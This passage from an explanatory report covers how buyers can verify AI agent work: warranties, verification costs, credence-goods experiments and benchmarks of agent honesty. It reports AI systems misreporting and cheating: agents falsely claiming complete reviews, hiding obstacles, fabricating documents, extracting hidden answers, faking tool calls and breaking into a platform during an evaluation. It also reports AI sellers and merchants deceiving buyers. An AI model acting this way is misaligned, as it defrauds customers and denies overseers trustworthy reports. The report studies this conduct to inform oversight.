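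But a warranty pays only for failures that the buyer discovers and can prove. If the buyer can do that for one failure in ten, the sellers' expected payments fall to $250 and $125, and the difference shrinks to $125. To compensate buyers in full on average, the promised payment would have to rise to $500,000. The seller would need to have that much money, and a court would have to enforce a payment ten times the size of the loss. Many courts reduce or refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to the harm.

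Bauer turns these three limits into one condition. Let v be the loss, θ the chance that the buyer can prove a failure, K the most the seller can pay, and m the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce. A warranty can separate good sellers from bad ones only if

v / θ ≤ the smaller of K and m × v.

One of Bauer's cases is a software project worth 300,000 in which the buyer can prove 85% of failures. For the warranty to work as a signal, the seller has to promise at least 300,000 / 0.85, or about 353,000. An insured seller in England can credibly promise that much, because Bauer's central assumption is that courts there enforce up to three times the loss, or 900,000, and the seller can pay 2 million. If the insurer excludes AI errors, the seller has only its own capital, which Bauer assumes is 15% of the insured amount, or 300,000. That is about 53,000 too little, so the warranty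 no longer works as a signal. In the United States it fails even with insurance, because Bauer puts the enforceable multiple at about one, which limits the payout to about 300,000.

The promised amount has to be larger still when the reviewer and the seller make the same errors. The buyer needs a reviewer to prove a failure, and a reviewer that relies on the seller's AI model tends to miss the errors they share. In Bauer's formula, the share of failures the buyer can prove falls from θ to θ × (1 − ξκ), where κ is the share of errors that are common to both and ξ is how much the reviewer depends on the seller's model. With κ at 0.6 and ξ at 0.4, the buyer can prove about 65% of failures instead of 85%, and the promised amount has to rise to about 464,000. A more skilled reviewer built on the same model doesn't remove this problem, so Bauer recommends rules on where the reviewer's model comes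 from.

Bauer says that the parameters are not estimates. The result for the uninsured English seller is fragile, because the seller could afford the original promise of 353,000 if its own capital were 18% of the insured amount instead of 15%. The κ value of 0.6 is the agreement rate that Kim and colleagues found, which includes agreement by chance and so probably overstates the common share. Bauer also declares a commercial interest, as the founder and managing director of a compliance and strategy consultancy who is preparing a book for practitioners on the subject. The argument about reviewers doesn't apply to questions that a mechanical test can settle, such as whether a program compiles or two ledgers agree.

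Extra insurance makes a warranty more informative to buyers only if the insurer audits the seller. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models an insurer that backs the seller's promise and may audit the seller. Without audits, careful and careless sellers pay the same premium on the insured part of the promise, so only the part that the seller covers itself distinguishes them. If a seller backs its promise with 1 million of its own money and 10 million of insurance bought at cost, the amount that signals its quality is 1 million without audits and 6 million if audits reveal its quality half the time.

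### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of WashU and Jane Wu of UCLA, extends the buyer's decision to a whole economy, in which the cost of automating tasks falls faster than the cost of verifying them. The cost to verify a task is

expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience.

A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experts can often foresee the outcome, but if their wages rise faster than their efficiency, using the best reviewers makes verification more expensive. Automation may also reduce the future supply of experts, because people gain experience by doing the junior work that agents now take over.

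Firms automate a task if an agent costs less than a person, and verify it if the cost is within a verification budget, the most they are willing to pay. This gives four zones of work:

| | Verification fits the budget | Verification exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Person cheaper than an agent** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

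If full review is the only option, the migration falls in the runaway risk zone, because the review costs $4,000 and the budget is $2,500. As more tasks move into the top row, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect businesses to check samples of the work instead of reviewing all of it.

Unverified work can be the profitable choice even when it is harmful overall. In the model, a firm sets its verification budget to minimize its spending on checks plus the share of expected harm it has to pay for. Liability, insurance premiums and reputational damage increase that share. If it is close to zero, the firm spends almost nothing on checks. Firms also have a reason to wait for others to check first, because one firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that its competitors can use for free.

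The migration shows how quickly willingness to pay can fall. Suppose that the rounding error, spread over ten files, overcharges the company's customers, and that many of them never notice. The total harm is still $50,000, but the company bears only part of it:

| Company's share of the loss | Its expected loss | Most it would pay for the safer agent, without checks | Best random sample | Chance of catching the fault |
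|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,500 | $1,250 | about 180 files | 86% |
| 40% | $1,000 | $500 | about 95 files | 63% |
| 10% | $250 | $125 | none | 0% |

If the share is below about 16%, opening even the first file costs the company more than it expects to save. The customers would gain from a check, but they don't know the migration took place.

### Where the money is expected to go

If agents can do most work cheaply, its price falls toward the cost of computing. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect profits to move to what remains scarce, namely the ability to tell good work from bad and the money to pay for failures. They expect vendors to sell an "indemnified outcome", a finished result with a promise to cover the loss if it is wrong. The winners would need enough capital to honor that promise and good records of past failures, which make checking cheaper. Expert reviewers might then cluster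 in a few large firms, leaving everybody else with unguaranteed automation. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) sums up the advice to companies by calling verification "a primary product".

The paper's forecast that vendors will compete on guarantees depends on failures being costly to them. The paper argues that strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit requirements "create the economic demand for verification". Where no one enforces such rules and the harm falls on outsiders, its model predicts that businesses will buy little verification.

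Catalini, Hui and Wu assume the model's main quantities, such as wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power, rather than measure them. They leave the full mathematical treatment of several extensions, including the market for verification, to a later version. Their verification formula multiplies an expert's wage by the entire time until the outcome is known. They justify this by saying the reviewer is responsible for the outcome throughout, but it makes slow tasks look very expensive to verify even when a competent review takes an afternoon.

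The main objection is that AI makes checking cheaper too. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang and colleagues had a model compare ten attempts at a task, test the points of disagreement against the source files, and look for errors in what the attempts had in common. Although the same model did the work and the review, the final products scored about six points higher than a single attempt, on average across five sets of long tasks. Producing roughly 26,000 attempts cost a little over $100,000, or about $4 each, so ten attempts cost around $40 before the review, much less than a day of an expert's time.

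Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that AI reviewers create false confidence because they share blind spots with the agents they check. They model this with a large "correlation penalty", whose size they assume. The evidence on shared errors supports the direction of the effect, but the gains in *VeriHarness* show that a reviewer with the same blind spots can still help if it uses evidence outside the work.

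Exact tests avoid much of the problem. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that write checking programs and mathematical proofs that the programs are correct. The difficulty then moves to the specification, which defines "correct" and which agents also help to write. Human and independent reviewers examined every specification and found defects, some of them in published standards. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes work that is hard to verify only because nobody has built the tools from work that calls for professional judgment or knowledge of the customer's situation. The first kind should become easier to verify as the tools improve, while the second will remain expensive to verify for longer.

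The migration is the easier kind of work to check, because the company could run last month's invoices through the old and new systems and compare the totals. If an agent sets this up for $100 and the comparison catches 90% of faults, it cuts the expected loss by $2,250, to $250, which is too little to justify opening even one file by hand. The company is better protected, and its spending on verification falls from $720 to $100. It would then pay at most $125 extra for the safer agent, compared with about $235 when the best random sample was its only check and $1,250 when it had no check. Cheap verification can therefore reduce the demand for honest agents.

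## Experiments: do buyers reward honest sellers?

Buyers can reward honest sellers only if they can recognize them and are willing to act on it. Researchers can learn little about either from sales figures, because vendors seldom change how honest they are without changing something else too. In an experiment, they can change one rule of a market and keep everything else the same. When buyers cannot judge the work, most such experiments use the credence-goods game, the market that Erlei tested.

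### The game and its predictions

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each seller posts two whole-number prices, one for the cheap treatment and one for the expensive treatment. Each buyer sees all the prices, then either picks a seller or stays out and receives 1.6. As before, a solution is worth 10, the treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and on average half of all problems are big and need the expensive treatment.

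If every buyer gets the right treatment, each treatment costs the seller 4 on average and creates a value of 10. Each sale then produces a net gain of 6, and the whole market produces 24. Prices only determine how buyers and sellers divide this total. Erlei works out what purely self-interested players would do under three sets of rules.

With no rules, sellers always give the cheap treatment, and competition pushes the price down to 3. The cheap treatment is worth 5 to a buyer on average, so each buyer gains 2. The seller earns 1 per buyer, which makes the total gain across four buyers 4 × 3 = 12.

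In the verifiable version, where buyers see which treatment they received, a seller must charge the price of that treatment, so it prefers whichever one has the larger markup. Buyers know the costs, so they can work out the markups. At prices of 3 and 7, each treatment earns the seller 1, so cheating gains it nothing. A buyer pays 5 on average and gains 5. The best offer that favors the expensive treatment leaves the buyer only 3, and the best one that favors the cheap treatment leaves 2, so competition drives out both, and the total is 24.

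Under liability, a seller must solve the problem but can still bill for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Buyers expect this, so they look only at the higher price, which competition pushes down to 5. Buyers gain 5, sellers earn 1, and the total is again 24.

In theory, verification and liability work equally well. But the result for verification depends on buyers calculating markups and sellers staying honest when they gain nothing by cheating.

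### What people did

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students play the game for 16 rounds, in 16 versions. A seller without customers also received 1.6, unlike in Erlei's version. The table shows the versions with competing sellers. Efficiency is the market's gain over everybody staying out, as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Rules | Efficiency, anonymous sellers | Efficiency, identifiable sellers | Big problems left unsolved, anonymous sellers | Buyer's average income, anonymous sellers |
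|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 14% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Verifiable treatment | 34% | 46% | 53% | 2.18 |
| Liability | 92% | 96% | 0% | 4.56 |

Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicts, but verification helped much less. With no rules, buyers bought 73% of the time, even though they earned less on average than the 1.6 they could have had by not buying.

Prices help explain why verification helped less than expected. When each buyer faced a single seller, only about 4% of the posted price pairs had equal markups on the two treatments. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which divides the gains evenly if the seller is honest. Buyers accepted these prices, which looked fair, but the seller earned 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, and so had a reason to provide the cheap one even when the buyer needed the other.

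Letting buyers identify sellers made little difference either, even though buyers saw their income after every round and so knew at once if a big problem remained unsolved. In the one-seller versions without liability, buyers bought again in the next round 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% of the time after a failed one, whereas in the relational-contract model a customer who notices one failure leaves for good. A dishonest seller also keeps half its customers happy, because the cheap treatment solves small problems. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their result with experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation did raise efficiency.

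Buyers rewarded assured quality by buying more often, but they paid hardly any more for it. When anonymous sellers competed, buyers bought 99% of the time under liability and paid 5.42 on average, compared with 5.35 when there were no rules. Liable sellers had to provide more of the expensive treatment for almost the same price, and they earned less than they would have by not selling. Every seller in the market was liable, so none could charge extra for being liable, and the result doesn't show that buyers would refuse to pay a premium.

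### Online ratings and repair bills

Real customers can ask strangers for advice. To test whether this helps, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter sent undercover customers to German computer shops (*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, 2023). The researchers had loosened the memory modules in otherwise perfect laptops. A competent technician sees this fault on opening the case and fixes it by pushing the modules back in, without new parts. Almost every shop in the main trial got the laptop working, so a customer could see that the repair had succeeded but not whether the bill was justified.

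In Berlin, the researchers visited 58 shops that had at least three online reviews. Shops with above-median ratings charged 43.48 euros on average, and those below the median charged 59.52 euros. Reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, and seldom about price. The ratings therefore reflected mostly what customers could judge, but they also predicted, to some extent, how a shop behaved where customers couldn't judge it. This is direct evidence for brand trust, though the price difference was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test.

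The ratings helped only if they were genuine. More positive reviews were associated with lower bills when the website Yelp recommended the reviews as reliable, and with higher bills when it did not.

Customers who guessed wrongly what was broken paid more than those who didn't guess. In five other cities, some customers emailed the shop a guess about the fault, as if they had looked it up online. Those who wrongly blamed the main circuit board paid 67.10 euros on average, even after the researchers excluded one bill of 450 euros, while customers who gave no guess paid 38.21. Those who guessed correctly paid 44.85, but the difference between that and no guess could be chance. A business that only partly understands an agent's work may be in a similar position to the customers who guessed wrongly.

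The better-rated shops in the experiment charged less, so they received no visible premium for honesty on each job. Any reward had to come from extra customers, but the researchers studied how shops treat customers and did not measure whether better-rated shops attracted more of them. Evidence from another trade, car repair, is less encouraging. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a study of undercover garage visits by the economist Henry Schneider, who found hardly any sign that concern for reputation changed how mechanics repaired or billed.

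### Disclosing what an AI seller is told to do

Erlei replaced the human sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and told it to maximize the seller's earnings. The buyers were Americans recruited online, and each market lasted one round. With no rules, 66% of buyers hired a seller when the sellers were human, but only 44% to 50% did when the sellers were AI. Under liability, 77% or 78% did in either case.

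The distrust was justified, because without liability the AI always gave the cheap treatment, while about 70% of the human sellers intended to treat every buyer honestly. But buyers couldn't always tell when to be suspicious. When Erlei gave one version of the AI data from the earlier human markets, it posted prices of 4 and 8 in the verifiable market. Both prices have the same markup, which in theory signals that a seller is honest. This version attracted 67% of buyers, as many as human sellers did, and still gave all of them the cheap treatment.

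In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. The most popular choices were to maximize the seller's own earnings and to maximize the combined earnings of seller and buyer. Some buyers saw only the prices and whether a seller had used the AI, while others also saw the objective. The results with no other rules were:

| | Objective hidden | Objective disclosed |
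|---|---|---|
| Buyers who hired any seller | 66% | 80% |
| Buyers who chose a self-interested AI | 53% | 11% |
| Buyers who chose an AI that maximizes combined earnings | 20% | 58% |
| Market income as a share of the maximum | 52% | 74% |

When buyers could see the AI sellers' objectives, most chose the one that maximized combined earnings, even though the self-interested AI was cheaper. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that buyers will pay for honesty. When the objectives were hidden, buyers favored the lower prices. The self-interested AI posted prices of 3 and 5 and always charged 5 for the cheap treatment, so its buyers gained nothing on average. The other AI posted 4 and 8, and if it also billed honestly, its buyers paid 6 on average and gained 4.

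Sellers had little reason to tell buyers their AI's objective. They earned 1.9 each when all the AI sellers were self-interested and buyers didn't know it, compared with 1.5 when sellers chose the objective and buyers saw it. Sellers didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a disclosure rule.

The buyers could trust the disclosure because the researchers guaranteed it was accurate. A vendor's own statement about its agent is much weaker evidence, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary to make such statements credible. Disclosing an AI's instructions is also useful only if the AI follows them. Yang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace and instructed its AI merchants to be honest, but under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims the merchants added to their listings were false.

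### When the buyer is an AI too

A business might let software choose its suppliers, and an AI buyer could in principle calculate the markups that students ignored. Erlei and Meub (2026) tested this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, as both buyer and seller.

At first the AI buyers stayed out of the market because prices were too high. Over 16 rounds the sellers cut their prices and most of the buyers entered. The buyers considered how low the prices were, not the incentives those prices gave sellers. Self-interested sellers kept giving the cheap treatment for almost every big problem. Buyers paid them about 4 on average, which leaves a gain of about 1 if the treatment is always cheap, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

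Letting buyers recognize sellers had mixed effects. Sellers with no stated objective left 87% of big problems unsolved when buyers could identify them and nearly all when buyers could not. Self-interested sellers cheated almost every time in both versions, at similar prices. Buyers' average income with these sellers was 0.87 a round when sellers were identifiable and 2.50 when they were anonymous, but that gap is probably mostly luck. Given the prices and the share of buyers who hired, average incomes should have been about 1.1 and 1.2 if half the problems were big.

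In these markets, sellers told to maximize combined earnings rarely cheated and attracted every buyer, but they lost money because they set their prices too low. This was the sellers' own mistake, since they never offered buyers a fair price to accept or reject.

The design also made fraud hard for buyers to avoid. All four sellers in a market had the same objective, so a buyer who left one cheat usually found another. The results therefore show that GPT-5.1 buyers tolerate fraud when the price is low, but not whether they would prefer an honest seller to a dishonest one, as Erlei's human buyers did. The results do suggest a risk in automated purchasing. An average active seller served about three of the four AI buyers, compared with one and a half in the human markets, so a low price brought a dishonest seller more business from AI buyers than from people.

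### Training and penalties for AI sellers

If buyers respond to what a seller claims, a vendor can win them over by training its AI on their choices. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches based on the Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, played by another AI model, read only the pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches, and in a second version also on the customers' comments. A stronger model compared new pitches with the product descriptions and counted the pitches that misrepresented the product.

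| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version trained on winning pitches beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points. In the version that also learned from comments, deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0%.

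Deception rose in all four cases even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But lies can't explain much of the extra success. Llama produced about three more misleading pitches per thousand and won about 60 more contests per thousand. In one version, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more than half, yet it won almost no additional contests. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. They were probably responding mainly to better salesmanship, and the training let a few more falsehoods through because no customer could catch them. The results were less consistent for social media posts, where the models competed for readers. False information rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts when it learned from comments, but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of Llama's.

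Yang and colleagues tested the reward for lying more directly by showing AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the dishonest listing contained only one invented feature, the most careful of the four models chose it 80% of the time, and the others at least 95%. Buyers like these would push honest merchants out of the market unless something else deterred lying.

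The researchers therefore added their complaint-based penalty, which lowers a merchant's rating and so its sales. The penalty applies only to complaints above the low rate that even honest merchants receive by mistake. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints.

To find out what changed the merchants' behavior, the researchers compared four groups of AI merchants over six rounds:

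- Merchants in the control group faced no penalty and received no note.
- A second group received a general note to reflect, but no penalty. Its false claims changed by no more than four percentage points.
- A third group received the same general note and faced the penalty. The penalty made almost no further difference.
- A fourth group faced the penalty and, after losing reputation, received a note to watch its ratings and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. With the note kept in memory, false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points compared with the second group, depending on the model.

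Lost sales alone did not stop the AI merchants from lying. Yang and colleagues attribute the fourth group's response to self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty. But they also report that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if lying cost them nothing. Much of the effect may therefore come from the note itself.

An AI vendor is in a better position than these merchants because its staff can retrain the model when they see customers leaving. But the simulation isn't evidence that customers do leave, because the researchers programmed sales to fall with reputation.

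### From the games to purchases of agent work

The games isolate causes well. Erlei's buyers moved to honest sellers because of the disclosure, not because of any difference in the quality of the underlying model. But such effects may be larger or smaller when a company is buying a software migration.

The stakes were small, with students in the 2011 experiment earning an average of 14 euros for an hour and a half. A company facing a $50,000 loss has more reason to study a seller's incentives, and more staff to do it, so it may respond better to verification than the students did.

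Repeat business also works differently in a game with a known last round, because sellers have a reason to cheat at the end. Buyers who expect this have less reason to reward good behavior earlier. A company that uses an agent every week has no known last round, and it can ask other customers about the vendor. The Berlin repair shops suggest that sharing experiences can help customers, even though a few students' private memories of sellers did not help in the experiment.

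In another respect, the games overstate how well reputation works. A player learns immediately that a big problem remains unsolved and which treatment failed, unlike the company with a hidden rounding error in its invoices. Liability is also perfect in the games because a seller cannot leave a problem unsolved, whereas real liability rules, like warranties, depend on somebody finding and proving the fault.

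The largest omission in these games is that players cannot hire an expert, so the games don't test whether buyers would pay for one. In theory, a buyer gains 2 in a market with no rules and 5 where liability guarantees a solution. An expert who could provide the same guarantee would therefore be worth up to 3 to the buyer, or almost a third of the value of the work. In the games with human players, buyers averaged 3.35 more under liability, which implies a similar figure.

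Hiring an expert doesn't guarantee better treatment either. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe another German study of computer repairs, in which undercover customers told the shop they had already visited a different expert. The shops fixed no more of their computers and charged them no less than customers who didn't mention an expert. A business can instead have its expert inspect the finished work before it pays.

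## Controlled tests of whether agents report their work truthfully

An expert can inspect an agent's work much faster if the agent's report is reliable. To test whether it is, researchers give agents a task, record every action, and compare the record with the report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this for long file reviews with a test called OverclaimBench, described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

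### Five file reviews

In each of the five scenarios, the agent has to write a one-page brief on a set of files. Its task is to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a company's computing infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240), or plan a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog (519).

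The tasks are long but possible. The tools work, nothing in the instructions encourages lying, and the files in each scenario fit into every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. The instructions also ask the agent to say how it scoped its review. Before the runs, the researchers planted one to four defects in each scenario's files, such as a billing service that stores full payment-card numbers.

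The researchers tested eight proprietary models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The proprietary models ran in their vendors' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

A program then counted the files each agent had touched, giving credit for a whole file if even one line unique to it reached the model. If an agent left any file untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the count. It classed the report as an admission if it disclosed the gap, an omission if it left the gap out, or an explicit overclaim if it stated that the review was complete. Omissions and explicit overclaims both counted as misleading. When Claude judged each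 report eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, which shows that it was consistent but not that its verdicts were correct.

### What the reports left out

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of their reports on those runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%, so 80.4% of the reports were misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra opened 136 of the payments service's 221 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but a customer would probably think the agent had read them all.

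A claim of completeness was therefore poor evidence that the agent had reviewed every file. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if they also claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of their claims would have been true.

The planted defects show what this can cost a customer:

| What the agent did | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
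| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not.

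Agents that admitted they had not checked everything missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to find. Their customers at least know that the rest still needs checking, but a customer who scored reviews only on defects found would rank the honest reviews last.

### Do stronger models report better?

The table gives the share of runs in which each model touched every file, and how often its reports misled.

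| Model | Touched every file | Misleading reports, incomplete runs | Misleading reports, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 0% | 85% | 85% |
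| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 47% |

If a vendor's more capable models also cost more, a business that pays more gets a more complete review but not a franker report. GPT-5.6 Sol misled less often than Luna overall because it finished more reviews. When the two models did not finish, they were about equally likely to hide it. Claude Opus 5 appeared franker than the other Claude models in the first experiment, but not in the second, which barred agents from passing work to helper agents. In the second experiment, Opus 5 misled in 75% of its 28 incomplete runs, compared with 61% for Sonnet 5 and 65% for Fable 5. The open-weight GLM-5.3 did about as well as Fable 5 across all runs.

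The percentages apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

### Where false reports are common and where they are rare

Agents make false reports in a small share of routine tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. In 616 of them (6%), the agent falsely said it had done something, such as issue a refund. These false successes made up 36% of all the agents' failures. They made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may report more truthfully when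 the customer can check, but telecom was the only set of tasks that allowed this, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

Concealment was much more common when something blocked the task. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. On average, the models hid the problem in 54% to 76% of cases, depending on the obstacle. When asked to download and analyze a nonexistent document, they made one up and saved it as the real one 45% of the time.

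Some newer models do far better on short tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated email, shopping and payment apps under pressure, for example from a usage limit or an order that appeared to come from a superior. Among the runs that an AI judge could decide, GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were deceptive in 15%, GPT-6 Astra's in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5's in none. Yet Opus 5 gave misleading reports in 36% of its OverclaimBench runs. The two tests use different judges and definitions, but the contrast suggests that truthful reports on short tasks poorly predict truthful reports on long, tedious ones. Greenblatt reported a similar pattern from experience.

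Reports are also accurate when software can check the work. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on advanced mathematics in a form that a proof checker can verify. Of the agents' 2,969 reports of success or failure, 2,959 were correct. GPT-6 Astra was right in 339 of 341. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled simulated robots and had to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they had succeeded. The models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts.

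An agent can also pass a test by cheating, which makes the result misleading. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An agent that cheats could still report doing so, but METR noted that this model also concealed misbehavior. Smyth and colleagues cite an earlier METR report that found more cheating on the hardest tasks and described agents fabricating accomplishments.

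### Why training might produce false reports

The leading explanation, which Greenblatt shares, is that training rewards work that looks finished, so an agent that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to have done everything. This does little harm on easy tasks, because the agent does the work it reports. But when a task is long and tedious, claiming to have done the work takes far less effort than doing it.

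According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. *OSReward* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that grade agents' use of computers. Several of them accepted a failed run because its record read like a completed task. In one *AgentDecept* task, agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own label, sent that instead, and received the higher score for task completion.

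These cases show that graders can reward false reports, but not how much of the overclaiming this causes. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, but they also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Some false reports may also be honest mistakes. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents ended 124 runs before their time was up, and in 14 of these they had done most of the task and apparently thought it complete. Such misjudgment can't easily explain an agent's claim to have read 239 proofs it never opened.

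### What reduces false reports

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to report problems. When Guo and colleagues added instructions not to guess and to report anything abnormal, concealment fell from 64% to 25% for a DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, also cut concealment by 23 to 40 percentage points, but many businesses impose such formats so that other software can read the answers. Asking is not always enough, since agents in OverclaimBench were already instructed to state the scope of their review.

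Agents gave fewer misleading reports when they divided the work among helper agents, because they left fewer reviews incomplete. In the second OverclaimBench experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use helpers in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. With helpers, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and agents reported 70% of the planted defects instead of 50%. Misleading reports fell from 46% of runs to about 31%, even though the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

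Separate AI judges did badly at spotting false successes. Advani compared them with a simple program that had learned which words and phrases tend to accompany false successes. When each could flag 10% of conversations for a person to check, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The judges tended to treat confident language as a sign that the agent had done the job. However, half the program's flags were false alarms, and it needs fresh examples for each new line of business.

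Vendors can also train models to admit failure, as OpenAI did by giving GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting it had failed. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never hid the problem when the document it had to download did not exist, but it still hid a missing download tool 73% of the time and a broken file reader 63% of the time. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, so the training seems not to have carried over to long reviews. The fine-tuning method in *Spilling the Beans* seemed to carry over better, but it deliberately made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the training questions, because it trained the model on its mistakes as well as its admissions.

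### What an agent's log can and cannot show

Customers can catch many overclaims without waiting for better training. The software that runs an agent can log every file the agent opens and every command it runs, and a short script can compare that log with the agent's report. In *AgentSWE* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but it had never run the version it delivered.

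The 1,000-file migration shows roughly what such a script is worth. Suppose a second agent reviews the files and falsely claims to have read them all. At OverclaimBench's rates, it would miss a fault 58% of the time, compared with 32% for a review that covered every file. If the script shows that it skipped files, and the agent goes back and does as well as a complete review, the company avoids another 26% of its $2,500 expected loss, or about $645. As with the invoice comparison, a cheap check gives the company less reason to pay extra for an honest agent.

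However, the agent must not be able to alter the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

Even an accurate log of the files an agent opened can't show whether the agent judged their contents correctly. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about 17% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read. Some agents approved a faulty proof after restating the wrong step in its correct form, apparently because they recognized a familiar argument and did not check the step as written.

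Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of fault over long jobs. They had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit in a new session, which should restore the original. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger by type of expense and later merge it again. After 20 such steps, the best three models, from early 2026, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, though most models preserved Python code almost perfectly. A log would show that the models had made the edits, even where they had damaged the content.

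A short trial also would not have shown the customer how well the models would do on a longer task. After two steps, GPT-5 had preserved 91.5% of the documents and Kimi K2.5 91.1%. After 20 steps, GPT-5 was down to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

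## Records of agents at work: false reports and what they cost customers

Some developers publish logs of their sessions with coding agents. These logs contain the user's requests, the agent's actions and reports, and the user's replies. Researchers can use them to see how agents report on real work and, when a user objects to a false report, what problems it caused.

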